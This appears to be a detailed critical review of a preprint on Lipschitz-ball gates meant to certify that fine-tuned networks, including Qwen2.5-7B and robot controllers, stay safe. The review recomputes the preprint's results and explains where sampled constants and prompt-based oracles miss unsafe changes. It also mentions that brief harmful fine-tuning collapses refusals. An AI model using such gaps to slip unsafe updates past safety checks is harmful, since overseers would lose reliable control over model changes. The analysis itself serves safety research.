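- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, led in a direction with a narrower basin and steeper sides.
- Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact.

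The last result is the biggest problem for a sampled constant, because a developer who monitored only general performance would not notice anything wrong. *AsFT* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in Llama-2-7B. The model tolerated large changes along the direction in which safety training had moved it, but only much smaller ones along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) give little reason to expect that one could find the few dangerous directions and test only those. Researchers located parameters on which a model's alignment seemed to depend, but freezing them during fine-tuning did not keep the model safe, so changes to other parameters can evidently make it unsafe too.

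### The GPT-2 experiment

Scrivens's theory paper contains one test on a language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Scrivens added LoRA matrices of rank 4 to the part of each attention layer that computes queries, keys and values. Across the 12 layers, these matrices have 147,456 trainable parameters, 0.12% of the total. To produce the verified model, Scrivens trained them for 30 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at a learning rate of 0.0005.

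In this experiment, a model is "safe" if its perplexity on held-out text stays below twice its value after fine-tuning. Perplexity after fine-tuning was 16.3, so the limit was 32.6 and the margin m was 16.31. A model that crosses the limit has become worse at predicting text, which has no direct connection with harmful output.

Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions at seven distances, from 0.1% to 50% of the norm of θ0. With the factor of 5, L came to 0.168. The reported results are:

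| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Radius used | 2.53 |
| Safe networks among 50 drawn inside the ball | 50 |
| Smallest margin among those 50 | 16.26 |
| Unsafe networks among 100 drawn outside | 8 |
| "Effective" true positive rate | 0.352 |

The estimate of L did not affect the radius. The value of m/L was 97, but the radius was capped at half the norm of θ0. Any L below 6.4 would have given the same ball and the same 50 safe networks (own arithmetic), so the experiment can't show whether 0.168 is a good estimate.

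The cap may well have kept the certificate valid. The steepest slope in the trials was 0.168/5, or 0.034. If the score were linear and its true steepest slope were 140 times that, the slope would be about 4.7 and the correct radius would be 16.31/4.7, or 3.5 (own arithmetic). A ball of radius 2.53 fits inside this, while one of radius 97 would be 28 times too large. But perplexity need not change linearly over such a distance, especially in a direction someone chose for its effect.

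The eight unsafe networks outside the ball are more revealing than the 50 safe ones inside. All eight lay more than 1.5 radii (3.8) from the centre, but Scrivens does not give their exact distances. An unsafe network at distance s has lost the whole margin of 16.31, so the slope between it and θ0 is at least 16.31/s. This lower bound is 4.3 at a distance of 3.8, about 26 times the estimated L, and 1.6 at a distance of 10, about 10 times L (own arithmetic).

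An unsafe network would be compatible with L = 0.168 only at a distance of more than 97, which is 38 times the capped ball's radius of 2.53 and 19 times the norm of θ0. If any of the eight unsafe networks was closer, the uncapped ball would have contained an unsafe network that just 100 random draws could find. This wouldn't refute the capped ball, because L might still be valid within 2.53, but it would show that L can't be extrapolated beyond the distances at which Scrivens measured it.

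Scrivens takes the smallest inside margin, 16.26, as confirmation that the Lipschitz bound is tight. If the bound were tight, the score would change almost as much as L allows. At the edge of the ball, L allows a change of 0.43, about eight times the largest change observed, 0.05 (own arithmetic). Perplexity barely responds to random changes of this size to the network, so the bound isn't tight for them.

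The true positive rate of 0.352 depends on how many networks Scrivens chose to draw inside and outside the ball, so it doesn't predict what share of safe training steps the gate would accept. Scrivens doesn't explain the figure, but it equals 50/142, the 50 safe networks drawn inside the ball divided by all the safe networks drawn, 50 inside and 92 outside. Drawing 100 networks inside instead of 50 would have raised it to about 0.52 (own arithmetic).

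### What a run without failures proves

If a share p of the networks in a ball is unsafe, the chance that n independent random draws are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p when every draw is safe, which is roughly 3/n. The bound is 1.5% for the 200 draws around the first robot controller, as given earlier, and 6% for the 50 draws in the GPT-2 and running-robot experiments.

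These limits are weak for a gate meant to run unattended. At a failure rate of 1.5%, a gate that accepts 500 random changes lets through seven or eight unsafe ones on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million draws with no failures, which would take two weeks at the robot oracle's 410 milliseconds per check (own arithmetic).

The limits also apply only to networks drawn in the same way as the test networks. This is a serious restriction when both the estimate and the test use random directions, because both can miss the same steep directions. For a linear score with 147,456 parameters, a steepest slope of 1 and a margin of 1, the nearest unsafe network is at distance 1. Sampling 100 directions and multiplying by 5 gives an L of about 0.036 and a radius of 28. A random network at the edge of that ball typically changes the score by only 28/384, or 0.07.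 Fifty out of fifty such networks pass, although a step of length 1 in the steepest direction violates the property (own arithmetic).

Scrivens also tried safety factors from 1 to 4 for the controllers and found no unsafe network at any of them. Because the test passed at every factor, it can't distinguish safe factors from unsafe ones, so it doesn't show that the smaller ones are safe. Failures should be rare even with no safety factor. If 250 trials and one test change come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the steepest of the 251, so the test change exceeds the largest trial slope with probability 1/251. Among 200 test changes, fewer than one should do so on average, and it would cause a failure only if it also pointed towards an obstacle (own arithmetic).

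Chen and colleagues word their own test more cautiously. They conclude, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal of harmful requests intact when noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each parameter. With 7.6 billion parameters, such a change has a length of about 870 (own arithmetic). Because the conclusion covers only a share of directions, it is consistent with their finding that even a small change in the worst direction is ruinous.

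Sampling could support the claim that a network is probabilistically Lipschitz. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues define this to mean that two inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with probability at least 1 − ε, given that they lie within r of each other. They prove the property for inputs, but the definition carries over to parameters. A gate built on it would have a small but nonzero false acceptance rate for changes drawn from the stated distribution. That rate would not necessarily hold for an optimiser's steps, which come from a different distribution.

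A better test would search for failures by following the gradient of the safety score towards the limit and checking whether the score crosses it inside the ball. Scrivens lists the lack of such adversarial analysis as a limitation. Finding no failures wouldn't prove L correct either, but the search would test directions that random draws miss.

### CLEVER and the objection to it

Researchers have debated a closely related question about inputs rather than parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image must change before a classifier changes its answer. CLEVER divides the classifier's margin by an estimated Lipschitz constant and caps the result at R, the trial radius within which it samples.

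At each random point near the image, CLEVER computes the gradient by backpropagation, the method used in training, and records its length. This length is the steepest slope at that point, so the factor of 1/√d from the ball experiments does not arise. The gradient may still be longer at some point between the samples. To allow for this, CLEVER groups the samples into batches, takes the largest length in each, and fits a distribution to these maxima using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L.

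The CLEVER paper acknowledges that it is unknown how close a sampled maximum is to the true one, so it uses extreme value theory. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) answered that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The combined network behaves almost as before, but random points almost never land on a jump, and the gradient between jumps is zero. CLEVER therefore rates the network as very robust.

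Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, because one could object that CLEVER was never meant for a function with no finite Lipschitz constant. The ramps make the constant finite, and narrowing them makes it larger while making a sample less likely to land on a ramp. He adds that a user can't tell from a good score whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), several of whom created CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for developers, who know how their network processes its input. A developer can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase passed its input through unchanged. The researchers tried this on a 121-layer image classifier with two input transformations that hide gradients. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102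 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so hiding the gradients no longer inflated the score. For comparison, the attack they used needed an average change of 0.206 to fool the classifier.

The reply addresses the staircase example but not the general objection. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is hiding the gradient and can remove it. But sampling can still miss steep regions that nobody knows about. If an attack succeeds at a distance below the CLEVER score, the score is too high. A score below the attack distance is reassuring but doesn't prove the estimate is good, because a better attack might succeed at a shorter distance.

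Weng and colleagues also give a formula that uses curvature, which would suit a network near a minimum. If b is the length of the gradient at the centre and a is the largest curvature anywhere within R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and

(−b + √(b² + 2am))/a.

When b = 0, as at a minimum, this becomes √(2m/a). The formula provably holds if a is a true upper bound, but Weng and colleagues also estimate a by sampling.

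For GPT-2, backpropagation could have given the full gradient of the perplexity with respect to all 147,456 added parameters at every sampled point. This would have removed the 140-fold shortfall for a linear score with little extra computation. The GPT-2 constant is based on 100 random directions, whereas CLEVER's published test on the large image classifier used about 205,000 gradients (200 batches of 1,024) and still gave only an estimate.

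## Moving the ball by verifying again

A single ball allows only small changes, so a network that keeps improving soon reaches the ball's edge. To go further, ball chaining has the oracle verify a network inside the ball, then draws a new ball around that network. Each new ball needs a new margin and a new L. In all the chaining experiments, L is a sampled estimate, which is usually lower than the true constant.

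### The chaining algorithm

Scrivens starts from a verified network and repeats five steps.

1. Run the current centre on the operating domain D and measure its margin m.
2. Try small changes around the centre, multiply the steepest slope by 2.5 to get L, and set r = m/L.
3. Search inside the ball. Estimate the direction in which the performance score rises fastest, take a step that way, and accept the new network if its distance from the centre is below r. Do this a fixed number of times.
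4. Pick the accepted network with the highest score.
5. Have the oracle confirm that this network is safe with a positive margin, and make it the new centre.

Only the norm test in step 3 takes little compute. Steps 1 and 5 rely on the oracle, and the rest of the algorithm also requires running many networks. If chaining on the 240-parameter controller used as many trials as the single-ball experiments, ten balls would need 3,000 trial changes to estimate L, and the 500 search steps would need another 5,000 to estimate directions. In return, the norm test would save 500 oracle calls (own arithmetic). The tradeoff is better for a language model, where backpropagation supplies the direction of each step and a safety evaluation takes much longer than the step itself.

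If L is correct, the verification in step 5 can't fail, because every network in the ball is safe. The verification then serves to measure the new margin. A failure would prove that L was too small, and the sensible response would be to return to the old centre and draw a smaller ball. The printed algorithm doesn't cover this case.

### Where the new territory comes from

Moving the ball enlarges the certified region only if the oracle measures the new network and finds that its true margin is larger than the soundness proof guarantees. If the search moves a distance s from the centre, the proof guarantees a margin of at least m − L·s. Dividing this by the same L gives a radius of r − s, and a ball of that radius around the new network lies entirely inside the old one (own derivation).

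The measured margin is often larger than the guaranteed one, as the earlier two-parameter network shows. Its safe region is a circle of radius 1, and its first ball, with centre (0.6, 0) and radius 0.4, excludes the safe network (0, 0.9). Moving 95% of the radius towards (0, 0.9) leads to about (0.39, 0.32), where the guaranteed margin is 0.02 but the measured margin is 0.50. Moving 95% of the new radius leads to (0.13, 0.71), where the measured margin is 0.28. This third ball contains (0, 0.9), so two re-verifications were enough to reach it (own arithmetic).

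Such a chain can't cross a gap between two separate safe regions because, with a correct L, every ball contains only safe networks and each new centre lies inside the previous ball. A controller that steers the robot round the other side of an obstacle may therefore be out of reach. A chain could reach it only through controllers that miss the target in that scenario, which a search that always picks the highest score is unlikely to choose.

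The oracle has verified the final network directly, so that network's safety doesn't depend on the chain. Anyone who already knew its parameters could have verified it with a single call. The balls let us use the networks in between without testing each one.

### Three chains on simulated robots

Scrivens ran chains of ten balls on three tasks, each with five random seeds. The first task was the obstacle course with the 240-parameter controller, with 50 search steps per ball. The other two used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose controller has 496 parameters, with 40 steps per ball. In one version of Reacher, "safe" means an average reward of at least −20. In the other, Scrivens placed two circular forbidden zones in the arm's workspace.

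The table shows one seed for each task.

| Ball | Course: margin | Radius | Reacher: margin | Radius | Reacher with zones: margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.0499 | 2.88 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.0347 | 3.84 | 0.223 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.0226 | 3.74 | 0.322 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.186 | 0.0222 | 3.69 | 0.302 | 0.029 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.0054 | 3.78 | 0.476 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
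| 8 | 0.082 | 0.0104 | 5.04 | 0.570 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0070 | 5.61 | 0.780 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The listed margins seem to be those of the network chosen at the end of each search, not those of the network at the centre of the ball. In Reacher, the fifth and sixth searches ended at the same distance from the start with the same reward, and their listed margins are also the same.

On the obstacle course, the score rose by 10.4% on average, compared with 2.95% in the earlier single-ball search. The controller in the table ended 0.120 from its starting point, or 2.4 times the first radius, and the average over all seeds was 3.5 times that radius. Scrivens reports no false acceptances. But a higher score meant passing closer to the obstacles. The margin fell by about 20% per ball, and by the end the robot passed within 0.050 units of an obstacle.

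In Reacher without forbidden zones, the average reward rose by 4.31, again with no reported false acceptances. The margin nearly doubled, the radii grew tenfold, and the controllers ended an average of 17 times the first radius from their starting points. Scrivens concludes that "improvement makes the system safer". This is almost true by definition, because the reward in this task measures both performance and safety. The run shows that chaining works well in the easiest case, where the two goals coincide.

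With the forbidden zones, the reward still rose by 3.21 on average, but the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 in the seed shown. On another seed, in 400 checks, the gate accepted the six unsafe controllers mentioned earlier.

There may have been more than six false acceptances. Scrivens reports none for the other four seeds, but also gives an average of 1.4 per seed with a standard deviation of 2.6. Six on one seed and none on the others would average 1.2. Six on one seed and one on another would give exactly the printed average and standard deviation (own arithmetic). Scrivens also gives a false acceptance rate of 0.35% of all checks. The rate among unsafe proposals could be much higher, because probably only some of the 400 proposals were unsafe.

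### A failed estimate of L

The most likely cause of these false acceptances is a sampled L that was too small. The seed in the table shows how unstable the estimates were. Between the third and fourth balls, the centre's margin fell slightly, from 0.045 to 0.041, but the radius more than tripled, from 0.058 to 0.192. The estimate of L must therefore have dropped from about 0.78 to 0.21, although the two centres were less than 0.058 apart (own arithmetic).

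Both values include the factor of 2.5. Without it, the steepest slope in the trials around the third centre was about 0.31. That is still higher than the fourth ball's L of 0.21, even though the third centre lies well inside the fourth ball. This doesn't quite refute the fourth certificate, because the proof needs only a bound on slopes measured from the fourth centre. But it suggests that the trials there missed steep directions that the previous trials had found. Scrivens recorded no false acceptances on this seed, so a poor estimate can go unnoticed.

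On the obstacle course, the implied L similarly jumped from about 8.5 to 24 between the fifth and sixth balls, whose centres were at most 0.022 apart.

The consequences of a false acceptance depend on how developers use the gate. If the arm runs every accepted controller, six unsafe controllers move it into a forbidden zone. If it runs only the controllers that pass step 5, the oracle can catch the unsafe ones before they run, but then safety comes from the oracle and the ball only narrows the search.

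Replacing the sampled estimate of L with a more cautious bound would reduce the distance the chain covers. On the obstacle course, the ten radii add up to 0.190. With L = 141, the value the sensitivity equation gave for a controller of the same size, the listed margins would give radii that add up to only about 0.011 (own arithmetic). Covering the original distance would then take many more balls, each with its own verification.

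### When a chain runs out of room

Each ball moves the centre by less than its radius, so the sum of the radii limits how far a chain can go. Suppose L stays the same and every margin is a fraction q of the one before. The radii are then r, qr, q²r and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only

r + qr + q²r + … = r/(1 − q).

If the margin falls by 20% each time, the chain never gets further than five times the first radius, or twice that radius if the margin halves each time.

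The arm with forbidden zones was close to such a limit. From the fourth ball to the tenth, its radii shrank by an average factor of 0.54 per ball. If they kept shrinking at that rate, all later balls together would, by this report's arithmetic, add only about 0.006 to the distance of 0.319 already covered. The reward had also stopped rising, staying at −9.8 from the sixth ball on.

If the radii shrink more slowly, for example as r, r/2, r/3, r/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, but it takes 12,367 balls to reach ten times the first radius (own arithmetic). A chain advances at a steady rate only if its margins stay above some fixed positive value and its Lipschitz constants don't keep growing.

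Scrivens says chaining demonstrates that unbounded travel through parameter space is feasible. But Scrivens also lists margin shrinkage as a limitation and expects margins to approach zero when the search pushes towards a safety boundary. Ten balls are too few to establish whether a chain would continue indefinitely. Distance is also a poor measure of progress, since two networks can be far apart in parameter space and behave identically.

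Choosing each new centre by its margin as well as its score could slow the shrinkage. Step 4 uses only the score, so it tends to pick networks near the safety boundary if the best scores are there. A larger margin would leave more room for the next ball, but this rule would require measuring the margin of several candidates.

### Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B

In the largest experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. Training changed only rank-4 LoRA matrices, which added 1,261,568 trainable parameters across 28 layers. The oracle consisted of ten adversarial prompts.

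The procedure differed from the robot algorithm. Judging by the counts, a training step that stayed inside the ball needed no oracle call. When a step left the ball, the oracle checked the resulting model, which became the new centre if it passed. Each new centre therefore lay outside the old ball and was verified only by the oracle.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps accepted by the ball | 158 of 200 (79%) |
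| Oracle calls | 42 |
| Oracle rejections | 0 |
| Sum of the 28 layer constants | 90.59 |
| Ball radius r | 0.0110 |
| Total displacement | 2.583 |
| Training loss | from 9.64 to 1.75 |

Scrivens reports no detected safety violations in 200 steps, but the run barely tests whether the ball's acceptances were safe. The 42 oracle calls match the 42 steps that the ball did not accept, so the oracle apparently never examined a model that the ball had accepted, apart from a check of the final model. The run does show how many evaluations the gate can save.

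The time saved is also uncertain. Scrivens estimates that the 42 calls took about 21 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for checking every step. But elsewhere the preprint gives the running time of the whole experiment as 754 seconds, which is less than 13 minutes.

### How much of the distance the balls covered

Scrivens describes the displacement of 2.583 as 234 times the ball radius. How much of this distance the balls could have certified depends on what the radius measures.

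Suppose first that the radius limits the length of the whole change, across all layers. The original ball and the 42 later ones could then cover at most 43 × 0.0110, or 0.47, which is 18% of the displacement. The 42 steps that left a ball would have to cover the other 82%, averaging at least 0.050 each, or 4.5 radii (own arithmetic).

The alternative is the per-layer check from Scrivens's theory paper, which weights each layer's change by that layer's constant. With a margin of 1 and constants that sum to 90.59, every layer can change by 1/90.59 = 0.0110 at once. The length of the whole change is then √28 times as large, or 0.058. On this reading, 43 balls could cover up to 2.51, or 97% of the displacement. They could cover more if the changes were concentrated in layers with small constants (own arithmetic).

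The reported chain lengths fit the per-layer check better than a limit on the whole change. Early in training, Scrivens needed a new centre every two steps. A full-size AdamW step is about 0.0106 long in each layer, as calculated earlier, so the first step from a centre just fits in the ball and a second in a similar direction does not. Across all layers, the step is about 0.056 long, five times the radius, so every such step would have exceeded a limit on the whole change (own arithmetic).

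If the per-layer check was used, the figure of 234 comes from dividing the length of a change across all layers by a limit for one layer. Measuring both over the same layers gives about 44 radii, which is close to the number of balls (own arithmetic). Even then, the balls may have certified much less than 97% of the distance, because 42 full-size steps out of the ball could account for up to about 2.4 of the 2.583.

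The chains later grew to seven steps, which Scrivens attributes to shrinking gradients. But AdamW largely cancels the size of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone wouldn't shorten the steps much. The chains would also get longer if the steps changed direction more often and so partly undid one another.

### The margin of 1

The radius of 0.0110 is 1.0 divided by 90.59. The 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts on which the model behaved safely, since Scrivens reports 0.98 in the same place for a later run with 50 prompts. But the soundness proof requires the distance to a violation, which is this share minus the lowest share that still counts as safe.

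In the later run, a share of 0.98, or one failure in 50 prompts, counted as not safe. Under that standard, one failure in ten prompts would also count as not safe, and it would lower the share by only 0.1. The margin is then at most 0.1 and the radius at most 0.0011, a tenth of the value used. A full-size AdamW step would not fit in a ball that small. For 50 prompts, the margin would be at most 0.02 and the radius at most 0.00022 (own arithmetic). A margin of 1.0 would be right only if a model counted as safe until it failed every prompt.

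Even the smaller radii would not be certificates, because a share of refusals changes in jumps and so has no finite L. The algorithm also requires a new estimate of L at every centre, but Scrivens reports only one sum and one radius for the entire run. If Scrivens estimated the constants only once, at the start, they provide little information about a model that has since moved many radii away.

### The run with 50 prompts

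Scrivens repeated the experiment with an oracle of 50 prompts from five categories of attack. The ball check accepted 151 of 200 steps (75.5%). The oracle examined the other 49 and rejected 20. The final model passed 98% of the prompts, and Scrivens recorded it as not safe.

Scrivens concludes that the mechanism and its guarantee of no false acceptances do not depend on the oracle, because the ball accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. But the gate measures only distance, so its acceptance rate would stay similar even if the oracle were much stricter or entirely wrong. The guarantee has to depend on the oracle, because the oracle determines the margin and therefore the radius.

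The preprint doesn't reveal whether a step accepted by the ball made the final model unsafe. It doesn't say what happened after the oracle rejected a step. There are two main possibilities:

- Scrivens undid rejected steps and returned to the last verified model. The final model must then have come from steps that the ball accepted after the last verification, so at least one of them was a false acceptance.
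- Training continued from the rejected model. The final model could then be unsafe because of a change that the oracle had already caught.

The second run reduced the loss by 69.1%, compared with 81.8% in the first, and ended closer to its starting point (2.093 compared with 2.583). Undoing rejected steps would produce both differences, but so could ordinary variation between runs. The experiment's logs would probably settle the question. Scrivens's preprint names the script for this run, but its public deposit contains only a single PDF, without code or logs.

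The 20 rejections also show how close an unsafe model can be to a certified one. If the gate used the per-layer check, each rejected model was at most one training step outside a ball, and so within about two radii of the ball's centre (own arithmetic).

### A chain is only as reliable as its oracle

If the oracle wrongly approves a centre, the whole ball around it is worthless. In a chain of balls, this risk recurs at every new centre. If the oracle has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each unsafe centre, the chance of at least one wrong approval among 42 unsafe centres is 34% (own arithmetic).

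The two Qwen runs suggest that this risk is substantial. The ten-prompt oracle approved all 42 models it examined, while the 50-prompt oracle rejected 20 of 49 in an otherwise similar run. Some of the centres in the first run might well have failed the stricter test. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If training keeps pushing the model towards a kind of harm that the prompts don't cover, the oracle will miss it at every centre.

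The robot's oracle has less of this problem if it simulates every scenario in D, because each verification then starts afresh and errors within D don't accumulate. If L also holds for scenarios outside D, every network in a single ball behaves much like the original there too, even though nobody has tested it. Chaining weakens this protection, because every centre is safe on D but behaviour elsewhere can drift further from the original with each ball.

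### Safe Bayesian optimisation

SafeOpt, the machine-tuning method described earlier, also expands its safe set by taking measurements and drawing new balls. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, it draws a ball of radius (ℓ(x) − h)/L around each setting x in the safe set, where h is the lowest safe performance and ℓ(x) is a lower estimate of f(x), the unknown performance at x. New measurements can raise ℓ(x) and so enlarge the ball.

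SafeOpt keeps all its balls, so its safe set is their union, whereas Scrivens's algorithm keeps only the latest ball. SafeOpt also tries the setting whose value is most uncertain among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, while chaining only moves towards a higher score.

A more fundamental difference is whether a test can do harm. For a physical machine, the oracle is the machine itself, so testing an unsafe setting may break it, and SafeOpt has to stay inside its balls. In the Qwen experiment, the oracle evaluated models outside the ball without harm, since a model that fails a test prompt can be discarded. The ball is therefore essential when testing is dangerous but only saves time when testing is just slow.

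The lower estimate ℓ comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts f together with a band of uncertainty. A valid band requires a bound on f's RKHS norm, which roughly measures how irregular f is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a bound from realistic knowledge of a machine. Implementations usually set the band's width by rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. With a common rule of thumb, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety in practice of algorithms whose safety depends on this bound.

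Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which uses the statistical model only to choose what to try next. For safety, it relies on L and on a bound E on the measurement error. If a measurement at x gives the value y, the true value is at least y − E. Every setting within

(y − E − h)/L

of x is therefore safe. This guarantee is deterministic, like that of a Lipschitz ball. When Scrivens contrasts the ball's certainty with the probabilistic guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation, the contrast applies to SafeOpt but not to LoSBO, which appeared two years earlier.

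Fiedler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 runs on each.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, rule of thumb | 1.93% | 3.95% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low | 3.16% | 0.859% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm | 30.40% | 0 |
| SafeOpt, norm bound twice too high | 68.34% | 0 |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 |

LoSBO had a nearly ideal L in these tests because the researchers had constructed the functions themselves, each with a single input, and could calculate the slope on a fine grid and add 10%. This can't be done on a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from trials when every violation matters, because the trials would already have to be safe. Scrivens's second step estimates L from trials at every new centre, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot.

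*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and the noise bound are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue for L on the grounds that engineers can interpret it as a limit on how fast performance changes with a setting, and may know such a limit from experience. That is plausible for a handful of controller settings with a physical meaning, but much less so for the 1,261,568 LoRA parameters in the Qwen experiment, because no engineer has experience of how fast refusals change with one of those parameters.

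## Comparison with gates that learn to recognise unsafe changes

A learned gate is a classifier trained on changes that the oracle has already labelled safe or unsafe. For each new change, it computes features, which are numbers describing the modified network, and predicts a label from them. Such a gate needs no Lipschitz constant and can accept large changes, so it is the obvious alternative to a Lipschitz ball. Scrivens argues against such gates, starting from a precise definition of what a gate should achieve.

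### Bounded risk and endless acceptance

Let δₙ and TPRₙ be a gate's false acceptance rate and true positive rate at step n. Scrivens asks for two things, which the theory paper calls the *dual conditions*:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on δ limits the risk over an endless run. If δ is 0.01 at every step, a gate that faces 500 unsafe changes has a 0.7% chance of rejecting them all, and that chance goes to zero as the run continues. If δₙ is 0.01/n², the chance of rejecting every unsafe change in an endless stream is about 98% (own arithmetic). The condition on TPR excludes gates that are safe only because they reject everything. If the TPR sum is finite, the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes on average, and the system eventually stops changing.

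### Why a lower false acceptance rate costs true acceptances

Let P⁺ be the distribution of features among safe changes, P⁻ their distribution among unsafe changes, and A the set of feature values that the gate accepts. Then TPR = P⁺(A) and δ = P⁻(A). Write ℓ(x) for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature value x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Weighting the unsafe distribution by ℓ gives the safe one, so

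TPR = ∫_A ℓ dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by a product of two integrals. For any α > 1, applying it to ℓ and to the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere gives

TPR ≤ (∫_A ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · δ^((α−1)/α).

Extending the remaining integral from A to all feature values can only make it larger, and it then no longer depends on the gate. Calling that factor C and setting β = (α−1)/α gives

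TPR ≤ C·δ^β.

C is finite if P⁺ and P⁻ have a finite *Rényi divergence* of order α, a measure of how different they are. The inequality is well known. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) lists it as "probability preservation", and *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves it as a lemma on event transfer. Scrivens also calls it standard and claims novelty only for the consequences of summing it over many steps.

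Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes are Gaussian with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is e, about 2.72. A gate with δ = 0.001 accepts at most 2.7% of safe changes, and the best possible test accepts 1.8%. Lowering δ a thousandfold lowers the cap on TPR a hundredfold (own arithmetic).

If δₙ shrinks as a power law, c/nᵖ with p > 1, its sum is finite. The bound then gives TPRₙ ≤ C·c^β/n^(pβ), which has a finite sum whenever pβ > 1. This requires a finite Rényi divergence for some α above p/(p−1). For the Gaussian features and δₙ = 0.1/n², the TPRs add up to at most 2.1 (own arithmetic), so even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would accept at most about two of them on average in an infinite run. Better training or a larger model can't raise this limit while the features stay the same. An ensemble can't either, because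 its combined vote is still one rule with one acceptance region.

The distributions may also shift from step to step, provided the Rényi divergence stays below a fixed limit. The extra condition for this case, pβ > 1, is equivalent to p > α/(α−1), which the original theorem already assumes. Scrivens prints the condition as p > α and treats it as a gap in the theory, so the extension is stronger than the paper claims.

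### Slower schedules and finite runs

The theorem fails for some schedules that shrink more slowly than any power law with p > 1. Scrivens gives the example δₙ = 1/(n·ln²n), whose sum is finite, and concedes that the best possible classifier may then satisfy both conditions. It does so for the Gaussian features, where its TPR at step n is roughly δₙ times e^√(2·ln n). The exponential factor grows faster than any power of ln n, so the TPRs add up to infinity (own derivation).

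Scrivens regards power laws as covering all practically relevant risk budgets. However, a gate's designer sets the schedule by deciding how strict the gate is at each step, and could choose the slow one. For this case, the theory paper relies on a second result about runs of finite length. Let N be the number of steps and B the budget for the sum of all δₙ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the test with the highest TPR for a given δ. That test's TPR rises more and more slowly as δ rises, so spreading the budget evenly maximises the sum of the TPRs, which is at most N times the best TPR at δ = B/N.

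With a budget of 1 and Gaussian features one standard deviation apart, this ceiling is 33 for ten thousand steps and 87 for a million. Scrivens compares these figures with 5,000 and 500,000 for a ball that accepts half of all changes. That acceptance rate comes from choosing changes of just the right size for the ball.

The theory paper calls the ceiling universal because it holds for every schedule, but the figure of 87 depends on the separation between the groups. The table gives the ceiling for a million steps and a budget of 1 (own arithmetic).

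| Separation in standard deviations | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

At five standard deviations, the learned gate's ceiling is higher than the ball's half a million. The ball's total would exceed it in a long enough run, because for Gaussian features the ceiling grows more slowly than any power of N. The ceiling can grow faster for other distributions. Suppose a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 for unsafe changes but clusters near 0 for safe ones, with density 0.1·x^(−0.9). A gate that accepts values below δ has a TPR of δ^0.1, and the ceiling for a million steps is about 251,000 (own arithmetic). The safe and unsafe distributions overlap everywhere, as the theorem requires.

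Scrivens also argues that keeping δₙ below c/nᵖ takes a number of labelled examples that grows as n^(2p), so a system that gains a fixed number of examples per step soon has too few. The proof takes a standard upper bound on a classifier's error and solves it for the number of examples. This shows how many examples are enough, but a gate might need fewer.

### The learned gates in the experiments

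Scrivens tested learned gates on the 240-parameter robot controller. Three of them ran for 500 steps:

- A small neural network, trained once on 200 examples, had an average δ of 0.37 and an average TPR of 0.42.
- The same network, retrained every 50 steps, accepted nothing after step 42.
- A gate that combined a control barrier function (a formula from control theory for staying out of forbidden states) with an adaptive estimate of the safety boundary had an average δ of 0.09 and an average TPR of 0.05.

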